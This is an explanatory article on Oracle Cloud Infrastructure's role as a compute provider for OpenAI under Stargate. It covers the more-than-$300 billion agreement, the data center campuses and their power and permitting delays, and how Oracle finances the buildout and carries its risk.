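# Oracle Cloud Infrastructure as a Stargate compute provider for OpenAI

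## How Oracle became OpenAI's supplier and what it agreed to provide

Oracle is an American software company best known for its databases. Its cloud unit, Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), rents out processors, storage and networks, and has become one of the largest suppliers of computing power to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Much of what OpenAI rents from OCI is in new data centers named after Stargate, a building program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, and Oracle. Oracle and OpenAI value their main agreement at more than $300 billion.

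In 2016, about a decade after Amazon began renting out servers, Oracle opened the service that became OCI. In the fiscal year that ended in May 2026, cloud infrastructure brought in $18.1 billion of Oracle's $67.4 billion in revenue, still less than the $24.5 billion from traditional software (Oracle, 2026). But infrastructure revenue had grown 77% in a year while software revenue shrank slightly, and Oracle attributed the growth to demand for training and running AI models.

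### Who builds, who leases, who rents

At a typical Oracle data center for OpenAI, a developer secures the land and power and constructs the building. Oracle leases the building, fills it with AI chips and networking equipment, and runs the data center as part of OCI. OpenAI pays Oracle to use the chips. Oracle is called the compute provider, meaning the company that owns or operates the chips and rents them to others.

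Abilene, Texas, the first Stargate campus, follows this pattern. Crusoe is developing the site in a joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure, and the venture leases it to Oracle. According to OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025), Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025. By late July, OpenAI was using them for early training (fitting a model to data) and inference (running a finished model to answer requests) while construction of the campus continued.

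Oracle's lease with the developer is separate from its contract with OpenAI, so the developer and OpenAI have no direct obligations to each other. Oracle's role also varies between contracts. Oracle reported that in most of the large AI contracts added to its order book in the first half of 2026, the customer either paid for the chips in advance or bought them and supplied them to Oracle. When the customer supplies the chips, Oracle runs hardware it does not own.

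### The end of Microsoft's exclusivity

Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019 and was its exclusive cloud computing supplier, through its Azure service. Oracle's first contract kept that arrangement in place. In June 2024, Oracle (2024) announced that it, Microsoft and OpenAI would extend the Azure AI platform onto OCI to give OpenAI additional capacity. Oracle advertised clusters of up to 64,000 of Nvidia's then-newest chips, but OpenAI soon clarified that it was still training its frontier models in Microsoft's cloud, as the technology news site The Decoder reported at the time.

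On 21 January 2025, the day Stargate was announced, Microsoft gave up its exclusivity on new capacity for OpenAI in exchange for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). This meant that OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before going elsewhere. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, described the change as clearing the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate. The OpenAI API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, still had to run on Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

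OpenAI signed its big agreement with Oracle in July 2025, while Microsoft still had a right of first refusal. A new settlement between OpenAI and Microsoft, announced on 28 October 2025, removed that right (OpenAI, 2025). In return, OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. In April 2026, Microsoft lifted the last restriction by agreeing that OpenAI could serve all its products, including the API, from any cloud (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner", and new OpenAI products appear first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Because the concessions came in this order, Oracle could take on OpenAI's training work more than a year before any company other than Microsoft could host the API.

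### The venture announced at the White House

President Donald Trump presented Stargate alongside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centers for OpenAI, starting with $100 billion immediately. The partners later also expressed the commitment as 10 gigawatts. SoftBank would be responsible for finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, would be chairman. Oracle was one of the four initial shareholders, with SoftBank, OpenAI and MGX, and one of the technology partners that would build and operate the computers.

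That company was barely set up. In June 2025 Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors that Stargate had not yet been formed, and The Decoder reported in July that no binding agreement set the role of either Oracle or MGX. In February 2026, The Information's *Inside OpenAI's Scramble to Get Computing Power After Stargate Stalled* (Gardizy, 2026) reported that the joint venture had no staff. The Decoder, summarizing the same investigation, added that the venture was developing no data centers and that the partners still disagreed about who was responsible for what. It also reported that OpenAI had tried to build its own sites, failed to find the financing, and gone back to Oracle and SoftBank for separate two-party deals.

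The investigation relies on three unnamed people, but it is consistent with what the companies had already put in writing. By July 2025 OpenAI was calling Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", a label broad enough to cover its dealings with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out AI chips. When OpenAI named five new American sites that September, it assigned three to Oracle and two to a partnership with SoftBank (OpenAI, 2025).

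Oracle's sites belong to Stargate only in name. SoftBank had no part in Abilene, and the data center trade publication Bisnow counted the July agreement with Oracle among the deals OpenAI had struck without SoftBank (*OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*). The obligations that matter for these campuses are in OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Oracle's leases with developers.

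### 4.5 gigawatts and $300 billion

The industry measures such campuses by their electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. On 22 July 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement with Oracle to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity in the United States in addition to Abilene. Together, Abilene and the new capacity would exceed 5 gigawatts and run more than 2 million chips. OpenAI did not give a price or specify whether the 4.5 gigawatts included power for cooling and other overhead.

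Oracle gave an early indication of the price in a June 2025 filing. It disclosed that one cloud agreement, with a customer it did not name, would bring in more than $30 billion a year from 2027, according to Oninvest's *Oracle signs one of the largest cloud contracts in history with OpenAI*. On 10 September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had signed a $300 billion contract with Oracle. The newspaper's sources said the contract would run for five years from 2027 and cover 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $300 billion cloud contract with Oracle, according to WSJ*.

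SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Oracle strike $300B cloud computing deal to power AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI confirmed the agreement the same day. On 23 September, a joint statement by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank put the "partnership" between OpenAI and Oracle at more than $300 billion "over the next five years" (SoftBank, 2025), so the figure has Oracle's backing as well as OpenAI's.

The companies' confirmed account differs slightly from the newspaper's report. The five-year period seems to start in 2025 in the companies' account and in 2027 in the newspaper's. The July statement gives the capacity as 4.5 gigawatts, while the September statement gives it as "up to" 4.5. A "partnership" that exceeds $300 billion is also a looser commitment than a customer's obligation to pay that amount. The joint statement includes no payment schedule or terms for ending the contract early.

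Oracle was to develop campuses in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location later revealed to be in Wisconsin. The companies expected these sites and a possible 600-megawatt expansion near Abilene to provide more than 5.5 gigawatts. OpenAI later pulled out of the Abilene expansion, according to the research group Epoch AI. By the companies' figures, the other three sites would still provide about 4.9 gigawatts, enough to fulfill the contract.

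Spread evenly, $300 billion over five years is $60 billion a year, which is 89% of Oracle's total revenue in fiscal 2026 and more than three times OCI's revenue that year. Across 4.5 gigawatts of capacity, that is about $13 billion per gigawatt per year.

Payments would start low and rise as campuses open, however, since OpenAI can hardly rent unfinished halls. The gradual start also makes $13 billion a low estimate of the yearly price of a gigawatt. If the capacity arrived steadily over the first two years and then ran in full for three, OpenAI would get 18 gigawatt-years for its money instead of 22.5, at nearly $17 billion each.

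Oracle's own forecast shows such a ramp. In September 2025, Oracle (2025) predicted that OCI's revenue would grow from $18 billion in fiscal 2026, a figure that proved accurate, to $32 billion, $73 billion, $114 billion and finally $144 billion in fiscal 2030. The first large jump, from $32 billion to $73 billion, falls in the fiscal year that begins in June 2027, which fits the Wall Street Journal's starting date better than the companies' phrase "the next five years". The forecast's total also favors the later date. It comes to $381 billion from all OCI customers, so if OpenAI paid $300 billion of it by mid-2030, the other customers together would account for only about a fifth.

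### The contract in Oracle's order book

Investors learned of the agreement through Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO), which are contracted revenue that the company has not yet recognized, usually because it has not yet delivered the service. Oracle adds the full value of a five-year contract to RPO when the customer signs, then subtracts from it as it supplies the computing.

Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) rose from about $138 billion at the end of May 2025 to $455 billion three months later, and its share price rose sharply on the news. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, most of the $317 billion increase came from OpenAI. Catz told investors that Oracle had signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three different customers that quarter, but the company published no breakdown, so OpenAI's exact share is not known. If OpenAI's entire $300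 billion commitment was added that summer, everything else accounted for only about $17 billion of the increase.

The backlog has kept growing, reaching $553 billion by the end of February 2026 and $638 billion by the end of May. In September 2026, Oracle (2026) reported $664 billion, after a quarter in which it signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts and delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to customers. This is the latest figure before the results due in December 2026. The backlog has grown by $209 billion since the September 2025 jump that drew attention to the OpenAI contract. In its results, Oracle did not name the customers behind this further increase.

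### Oracle among the other clouds

In September 2025, within two weeks of the RPO announcement, Oracle replaced Catz with two co-chief executives: Clay Magouyrk, who had run OCI, and Mike Sicilia, who had run its industry-specific software. Oreskovic (2025) reports in *OpenAI's Stargate puts on a Texas-size show* that Magouyrk was in Abilene that same week, discussing data center plans with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

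OpenAI is Oracle's largest known AI customer but was far from the first. When it signed up in 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI, the music generator Suno, the model developer Reka and Nvidia were already using Oracle's AI clusters. Oracle is also a customer of OpenAI. It began building GPT-5 into its database and business applications in August 2025, and its AI database lets customers choose between ChatGPT and rival models from Google and xAI. Oracle and Nvidia are also building two supercomputers, Solstice and Equinox, for the US government's Argonne National Laboratory. The larger is to have 100,000 Nvidia chips.

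Amazon, Microsoft and Google all run bigger clouds than Oracle, and Amazon and Microsoft also compete for OpenAI's business. Besides the $250 billion for Azure, OpenAI has an older $38 billion contract with Amazon, which it extended in February 2026 by $100 billion over eight years, as Index.vn reported. The extension averages $12.5 billion a year, about a fifth of the Oracle average. The three larger cloud companies are also Oracle's partners. Oracle installs its database service in their data centers, and in 2025 it was planning 71 such sites. Oracle also competes with specialists such as CoreWeave, which do much the same work for OpenAI but have no decades-old software business to bring in money while they build data centers.

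### A lease without Oracle

OpenAI has since arranged to lease one very large site directly from the data center's owner rather than go through Oracle. On 17 August 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, partly on the grounds of a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will be the tenant, as Oracle is in Abilene. The press calls it a 10-gigawatt campus, after the new energy infrastructure that will support it. The computers will get about 8 gigawatts of this IT power, which excludes cooling and other overhead. The site is still larger than Oracle's entire 4.5-gigawatt agreement.

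If OpenAI drops Oracle, someone else has to reassure the lenders. In July, The Straits Times' *Nvidia in talks with OpenAI to guarantee $322b financing for data centre* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia might guarantee roughly $250 billion of the data centre lease and its debt (the headline is in Singapore dollars), and might separately finance up to $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases. The newspaper described such a deal as OpenAI's first step toward controlling its own infrastructure instead of renting it from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle.

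The guarantee Nvidia signed in August is smaller. It supports the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts. Pulse 2.0's *Nvidia Backs OpenAI’s Ohio AI Campus With Up To $105 Billion Guarantee* cites a securities filing in which Nvidia caps its total payments at $105 billion. Deutscher (2026) writes in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that Nvidia would reportedly cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandoned the lease and no other tenant came forward. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up the shortfall in its value, up to the cap. Nvidia gets a site that will use only its chips, and it is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy.

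"Control" may overstate OpenAI's role, since SB Energy will own and run the building, and OpenAI did not specify in its announcement who will own the chips. The lease also won't replace the Oracle contract soon. OpenAI will pay rent only as finished capacity becomes available, and it expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and the last of the campus in 2032. The five-year Oracle contract also ends in 2032, if the Wall Street Journal's dates are right.

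## The data centers: construction, chips, power and delays

Abilene is the furthest along of the campuses Oracle leases for OpenAI, and the only one known to be running. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, by the research group Epoch AI, is the most detailed public record of the campus's construction. It draws on satellite and drone images, regulatory filings and company statements.

### Abilene, building by building

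Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings around the end of May 2024, and Building 1 was fully running about sixteen months later. The campus has eight buildings, each with 103 megawatts of IT power.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Satellite images, Crusoe announcement |
| 24 December 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing, satellite images |
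| 23 May 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |
| 10 September 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 1 November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | Epoch AI's estimate |

The September 2026 figure is the most reliable because it came from Oracle. Clay Magouyrk told investors that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity". Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips are installed and ready to use.

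The November date is much less certain. Epoch AI noted that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. It assumed Building 3 opened about seven months later, in April, and so added seven months to March. But Epoch AI's own timeline has Building 3 opening in late May. Adding eight months instead would put Building 8's opening in late November, which fits better with Oracle still calling the campus "nearly complete" on 20 November.

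### Why 824 megawatts is also 1.2 gigawatts

Crusoe advertises Abilene as a 1.2-gigawatt campus. Epoch AI's figure for the same eight buildings is 824 megawatts because it counts only IT power, while Crusoe's also includes cooling, power conversion losses, and everything else on the site. The campus's two substations, of 200 megawatts and 1 gigawatt, add up to 1.2 gigawatts.

If cooling and losses used the whole 376-megawatt gap, they would add 46% to the computers' consumption. That is a lot for a modern liquid-cooled site, so some of the gap is probably headroom for hot days and equipment failures. Oracle uses the 824-megawatt figure, since Magouyrk's 75% matches 618 megawatts out of 824.

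### Making the chips work as one machine

Oracle installs the chips in racks. A GB200 rack connects 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors so closely that software can treat them almost as one very large chip. Epoch AI assumes about 50,000 processors per building, which would mean roughly 700 racks in each building and 400,000 processors on the campus. Epoch AI thinks some are the newer B300 model.

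Such a rack draws more than 100 kilowatts and produces too much heat for air to carry away. Liquid flows through metal plates mounted on the chips, and chillers outside the building remove the heat. The chillers are visible from above, so Epoch AI can use them to judge how close a building is to opening.

The network between racks matters as much as the chips. When many racks train one model, each processor computes its share and exchanges results with the others before the next step. Processors that finish early have to wait, so one congested link can idle thousands of them. Oracle's network lets a processor write directly into another machine's memory, bypassing that machine's operating system. Oracle sells clusters built this way as Supercluster and has advertised them with up to 131,072 Blackwell processors.

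In October 2025 Oracle announced a larger design, Zettascale10, and described it as the network underlying the Abilene cluster. Each processor's network card connects to several switches on separate networks. If one network slows or fails, traffic moves to another and the training run can continue.

Oracle advertises Zettascale10 with up to 800,000 Nvidia processors across several data centers, about twice what Epoch AI estimates for the finished Abilene campus. Oracle claims a maximum speed of 16 zettaFLOPS (one zettaFLOPS is a billion trillion operations per second), while Epoch AI estimates about 2 for Abilene, counting 8-bit arithmetic. The difference in processor count explains only a factor of two in this roughly eightfold gap. The remaining factor of four probably comes from Oracle counting lower-precision arithmetic, which is faster.

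### The chips on order

In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 GB200 processors for Abilene. That matches Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 per building, so the last two buildings should roughly complete the order.

Shackelford County is to get Vera Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell. On 20 November 2026, Oracle expected to hand over the first racks there in "the coming weeks". The new chips provide considerably more computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* covers a neighboring site that Epoch AI expects to use Rubin chips, and its projection works out to about 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 for Oracle's Abilene buildings. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023.)

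Oracle has also ordered chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. In October 2025 the companies announced an initial deployment of 50,000 MI450 processors, starting in the third quarter of 2026. The order is about enough for one Abilene building, and the companies described it as a cluster open to Oracle's customers generally. Oracle's November 2026 update on its OpenAI campuses mentions only Nvidia chips.

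### The expansion that went to Microsoft

Oracle and OpenAI had planned another 600 megawatts next to the eight buildings. Land clearing began in November 2025, but they never signed for the space. According to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026), they dropped the plan in March 2026 after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the site, and Nvidia helped those talks along. Nvidia wanted its own chips there instead of AMD's, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

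Oracle responded on 9 March by calling the coverage of Abilene "false and incorrect". It said that it and Crusoe were working "in lockstep", that two buildings were operational, and that it had finished leasing the additional 4.5 gigawatts it needed for OpenAI. None of this contradicts the report that the expansion would not go ahead. Ed Ludlow, one of the Bloomberg reporters, replied that the companies were "not moving ahead with the planned expansion lease" and that the 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track. Tom's Hardware calls his post a correction, but the post does not retract the main claim.

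OpenAI soon confirmed that claim. Sachin Katti, its head of compute infrastructure, wrote that the company had considered expanding Abilene but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He did not cite financing as a reason in the remarks quoted in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want* (O'Brien, 2026).

Microsoft took the site on 27 March. Crusoe is putting up two buildings there for Microsoft. Epoch AI expects them to open in September and November 2027, with a combined 672 megawatts of IT power. They will have their own 900-megawatt power plant.

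### The other campuses

Oracle has four more large US campuses under way for OpenAI. The planned power figures in the table come from the developers unless otherwise noted, and not all developers count cooling the same way.

| Site | Developer | Planned power | Power source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 1.4 GW | Unconfirmed | Fully permitted; first Vera Rubin racks due |
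| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Nearly 1 GW | Grid, with a proposed nuclear supply deal | Transmission line awaiting approval |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | More than 1 GW | Grid (DTE Energy) | State approved the power contracts in December 2025 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Stack and BorderPlex Digital Assets | 2.45 GW of fuel cells; 1.75 GW of IT power by Epoch AI's estimate | On-site gas fuel cells | Under construction, without a gas supply |

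Shackelford's permits have become more valuable since Texas introduced a moratorium on data center approvals (Industrial Info Resources, *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*). Saline Township's board refused to rezone the farmland for the project in September 2025. The developer sued, and a settlement the next month let the project go ahead.

The Port Washington data center faces a delay in the approval of a $1.4 billion transmission line. Landowners organized against the line, and on 6 August 2026 Wisconsin's Public Service Commission withdrew its earlier finding that the application was complete (Tomich, *Wisconsin tells $1.4B data center power line to start over*, 2026). The transmission company, ATC, therefore had to restart a six-month process (Wisconsin Watch, *Wisconsin regulators send ATC back to the drawing board*, 2026). ATC had filed a revised application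 by mid-September (Kiefer, *ATC restarts push for grid upgrades serving Port Washington data center*, 2026).

Six months from then is March 2027, and ATC still has to build the line. Vantage planned to open the campus in the second half of 2027. *Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети* (2026), on the Russian trade site ServerNews, cites The Register in reporting that researchers at Aterio warned that this date was in doubt. The local utility, We Energies, had assured investors that the project was on schedule, according to Wisconsin Watch's *We Energies says Oracle dispute won’t derail Port Washington data center* (2026). But it did so in July, before the commission's decision, when the question was whether Oracle's legal challenge to the state's new credit rules would cause a delay.

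We Energies has since proposed to let Oracle draw on the Point Beach nuclear plant. It argues that the deal could save its other customers millions in fuel costs (Kiefer, 2026, *We Energies strikes deal to power Oracle data center with nuclear energy*). Oracle would still need the line to deliver that electricity.

### Project Jupiter and the missing gas

Jupiter is the largest campus and has the most serious power problem. Construction began in October 2025. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* estimates that it will finish at the end of 2028. Epoch AI chose this date, a year after the one in a stormwater permit, to be cautious.

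The developers first planned gas turbines and diesel generators, then switched to Bloom Energy fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it. The fuel cells still need a gas pipeline. In January 2026, Transwestern, a unit of Energy Transfer, asked federal regulators to approve one about 17.77 miles long, called Green Chile, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). It would carry up to 400 million cubic feet of gas a day, a flow that carries about 5 gigawatts of energy. Fuel cells convert roughly half of that energy to electricity, so the pipeline could deliver about enough gas to run the entire campus.

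Transwestern used a federal procedure called prior notice, which lets a pipeline company build without a full review if nobody objects in time. The Interior Department reviewed the pipeline's crossing of 16 miles of public land in 14 days under emergency rules, according to the Bureau of Land Management's *BLM issues rights-of-way for Green Chile Natural Gas Pipeline*.

By those figures, less than two miles of the route lie outside federal public land, and New Mexico owns part of that stretch. In March and again in July, the state's land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused to let the pipeline cross it. *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026) reports that she saw "no significant benefits for state lands" and called the burden on water and other natural resources "extreme". Oracle had told the federal regulator in May that "time is of the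 essence". On 14 August, one day before the pipeline was due to enter service, Transwestern postponed the start to 1 February 2027.

Oracle then sent the developer a notice of force majeure, which became public on 24 September. A force majeure clause excuses a party from its contractual obligations when events outside its control interfere. Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, explains that Oracle wanted to be able to postpone its payments if the campus misses its 2028 target, not to leave the lease.

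Oracle nevertheless said that Jupiter "remains on our planned schedule". Blue Owl, whose subsidiary received the notice, said that the project's financial commitments had not changed. The notice can be consistent with both statements, since a tenant can expect a building on time and still protect itself in case it comes late. A pipeline that opens in February 2027 would leave almost two years before the end of 2028, but the February date is uncertain because Transwestern set it without having the state's permission.

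It might not need that permission. In a 2021 case over the PennEast pipeline, the US Supreme Court ruled that a company with federal approval for a gas pipeline can take state-owned land through eminent domain. This makes the federal review more important, and New Mexico's attorney general has criticized that review as "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*).

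Oracle has looked for other ways to power the site, including bringing in gas by truck, as it has done for more than a year at a data center in Salt Lake City, according to Gentin (2026) in *Oracle to consider delivering natural gas by truck to Project Jupiter*. Trucked gas could start up part of the campus but hardly all of it. A tanker of liquefied gas carries somewhat less than a million cubic feet, so replacing the pipeline's full flow would take nearly 500 deliveries a day.

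Connecting to the grid is another option, but the proposal has caused a new dispute. In October, Doña Ana County's commissioners voted 5–0 to authorize a notice that a proposed connection to the utility El Paso Electric might breach the bond agreement behind the project's tax breaks (Willis, 2026, *Doña Ana County commissioners authorize potential Project Jupiter breach notice*).

The fuel cells also need an air quality permit. The state supreme court let the permitting process resume in September, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). By early November, the developers and the state were asking for a later hearing. Gentin's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that this was the first time the developers had wanted to slow the permit down, and that the buildings they had put up still had no power.

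### Earlier reports of delays

In December 2025, well before the dispute over Jupiter's gas, Bloomberg reported that Oracle had pushed back some of its data centers for OpenAI from 2027 to 2028, mainly because of shortages of workers and materials. Oracle replied that there were no delays at any site it needed to meet its contractual commitments. That leaves open the possibility of delays at other sites, and outsiders can't check the claim because the contract's delivery dates are secret.

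Abilene has fallen somewhat behind schedule. According to a regulatory filing, Building 4 was due by March 2026, but Epoch AI counts it as running only from late May. When Crusoe announced the last six buildings in March 2025, it expected to energize them in mid-2026, and Oracle was still finishing the campus that November. These delays of months look easier to fix than those in Wisconsin and New Mexico, where faster construction can't make up for missing permits.

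### Electricity and water

If Abilene drew its full 1.2 gigawatts all year, it would use about 10.5 terawatt-hours, as much as a million American homes. Most of its electricity comes from the regional grid, which nearby wind farms help supply. The site also has a 350-megawatt gas plant, which could supply less than a third of that maximum. O'Brien notes that Oracle has described the plant as a backup. On a visit in 2025, however, Sam Altman said, "We're burning gas to run this data center."

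Abilene uses little water for its size because its cooling liquid circulates in a closed loop. The companies say each building takes about a million gallons to fill once and then about 12,000 gallons a year to top up. The campus total is 8 million gallons at the start and roughly 100,000 a year afterward. These figures exclude water used by the power plants that supply the site. Saving water this way also takes more electricity, because chillers that release heat into dry air generally need more power than systems that evaporate water.

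In September 2024, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors that Oracle was designing a data center powered by three small modular nuclear reactors. The known plans for the OpenAI campuses include no such reactors, and the only nuclear power available is from the Point Beach plant, which opened in the 1970s.

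## How Oracle pays for the buildout and who bears the risk

The campuses Oracle leases for OpenAI involve two sets of debt. Developers borrow to construct the buildings, and their lenders rely on the rent Oracle has agreed to pay. Oracle raises its own money for the chips, which cost much more. At Abilene, the developers raised about $15 billion, while Oracle's chip order was worth about $40 billion.

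### Loans for the buildings

JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion for the Abilene data center in two loans, the Financial Times reported in May 2025, and Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion of cash. Oracle signed a 15-year lease, which makes the loans possible because the bank is in effect relying on Oracle to pay its rent. Oracle would still owe that rent even if OpenAI stopped paying Oracle. If Oracle stopped paying too, JPMorgan would need a new tenant for a very large data center in West Texas. Microsoft's decision to take the site next door suggests that such tenants exist, at least while demand for AI computing is high.

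Vantage's campuses needed bigger loans. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that banks led by JPMorgan and MUFG were arranging $38 billion, with $23.25 billion for Shackelford County and $14.75 billion for Port Washington. The loans were to run for four years, with options to extend. If the leases are as long as Abilene's, Vantage will have to refinance long before the leases end, at an interest rate that depends on how creditworthy lenders consider Oracle at that time.

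In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl would not fund the $10 billion campus in Saline Township, Michigan. Lenders had asked for stricter terms as Oracle's debts grew. Oracle replied that the developer, Related Digital, had chosen a different equity partner. Blue Owl's withdrawal may have made the financing more expensive, but by April 2026 the project reportedly had $16 billion, including $14 billion in investment-grade bonds arranged by Bank of America.

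Oracle's lease commitments have grown quickly. At the end of August 2026 it had promised $288 billion in rent on leases that had not yet begun, nearly all for data centers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). None of this is on Oracle's balance sheet yet, because a company records a lease there only when it gets the use of the property. CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits* put the figure at $100 billion in the summer of 2025 and $248 billion a quarter later. Bryant (2025), in *Oracle’s $248 Billion Rent is Next AI ‘Bombshell'*, complained that the $248 billion figure came out only the day after Oracle's earnings release and analyst call.

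The $288 billion is more than twice what Oracle owes its lenders, though this comparison is somewhat exaggerated because the total includes rent due many years from now. A more serious problem is that the leases outlast the customer contracts meant to cover them. In its annual report, Oracle (2026) warned that its leases typically do not match its customer contracts in length or price, and that it might be unable to find new users for the space. If OpenAI left when its five-year contract ended in 2032, Oracle could still owe around ten years of rent on a 15-year lease.

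### Paying for the chips

Oracle's capital expenditure, most of it on data center equipment, reached $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026. Stan (2026) points out in *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* that this was $5.7 billion more than Oracle had forecast. For fiscal 2027, Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion. Pulse 2.0 reported that Oracle's chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, expected about $70 billion of that to come from the company's own cash and the rest from customers' prepayments.

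The table totals the outside money Oracle raised between June 2025 and November 2026, based on its published results and the share and debt sale it completed that November.

| Source | Amount | Who loses if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds and other debt | $53 billion | Lenders, if Oracle defaults |
| Common and preferred shares | $35 billion | Shareholders |
| Large customer prepayments | $16 billion (to August 2026) | Customers, if Oracle fails to deliver |
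| Short-term equipment financing, net of repayments | $2.5 billion (to August 2026) | Suppliers and other short-term creditors |

Prepayments should become more important. Oracle (2026) said in June 2026 that its large AI contracts included $75 billion of prepaid and customer-supplied hardware, but it had received only $4.6 billion in large prepayments by then. Customers will supply some of the rest as chips instead of cash.

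These terms may not help Oracle much with OpenAI, which signed its main agreement months before the contracts Oracle has described this way. OpenAI could be one of the customers that prepay, since Oracle doesn't name them, but Oracle probably has to finance most of the chips for the original agreement itself.

Vendor financing, in which a supplier lends to its customer or lets it pay later, was still small in August 2026. Nvidia has been trying to make such credit easier to get, and that month it lined up half a dozen financial companies, including Apollo, Blackstone and Goldman Sachs, to finance $500 billion of AI infrastructure purchases (Campbell, *Filling In the Gaps in Nvidia’s $500 Billion Financing Pitch*). In October, Oracle, SpaceX and Broadcom were all seeking billions in debt for chips. Ehsan objected that the chips would be obsolete before the loans came due (*SpaceX, Broadcom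 and Oracle All Want Billions in AI Chip Debt*, 2026).

Oracle was reportedly talking to Apollo and Goldman Sachs that month. On 20 November Oracle said its vendor financing was in place and called any further talks with vendors "just additional options". It did not name a lender or give an amount, so the outcome of the talks with Apollo and Goldman Sachs is unclear.

### One quarter's cash flow

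Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. In the quarter to August 2026, Oracle (2026) reported operating cash flow of $23.1 billion and capital expenditure of $28.5 billion:

$23.1 billion − $28.5 billion = −$5.4 billion

The $23.1 billion included $11.4 billion of large customer prepayments. Without them, free cash flow would have been −$16.8 billion.

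Oracle classifies these prepayments as having a "significant financing component", which means that customers pay so early that they are partly lending Oracle money. Oracle repays them in computing, and when it delivers, it records revenue but receives no new cash. The prepayments therefore raise cash flow now and lower it in later years, including years when Oracle has promised investors large surpluses.

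At the end of August, Oracle had $125.3 billion in borrowings and $36.4 billion in cash. Borrowings fell by about $4 billion over the quarter, but only after Oracle sold $20 billion of new shares. Interest cost it $1.4 billion that quarter, 55% more than a year earlier and about a fifth of its operating income.

### Thin margins

The Information reported in October 2025 that Oracle was barely earning enough from renting out chips to justify its heavy borrowing. From June to August 2025, Oracle took in about $900 million from renting out servers with Nvidia chips and made a gross profit of $125 million, or 14% of that revenue. It was losing money on some of the newest chips, partly because it pays for a data center before customers start paying to use it.

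Oracle answered at a meeting with analysts later that month that it expected gross margins of 30% to 40% on AI infrastructure over the life of a contract. It gave the example of a six-year, $60 billion contract with a 35% margin. Both accounts can be true, because a company opening data centers quickly always has some that cost money but don't yet bring in revenue.

Between the summer quarters of 2025 and 2026, Oracle's quarterly revenue from cloud and software rose by $4.25 billion, nearly all of it from cloud infrastructure. The cost of providing those services rose by $2.8 billion. By this rough measure, Oracle kept about 34 cents of each additional dollar, within the range it had given. Subtracting the $0.5 billion increase in interest leaves about 22 cents. The margin on AI chips alone is probably lower, because cloud infrastructure also includes database services, which tend to be more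 profitable.

In October 2025, Oracle set fiscal 2030 targets of $225 billion in revenue and $21 in adjusted earnings per share. A year later, Oracle (2026) repeated both, along with an adjusted operating margin of at least 40%.

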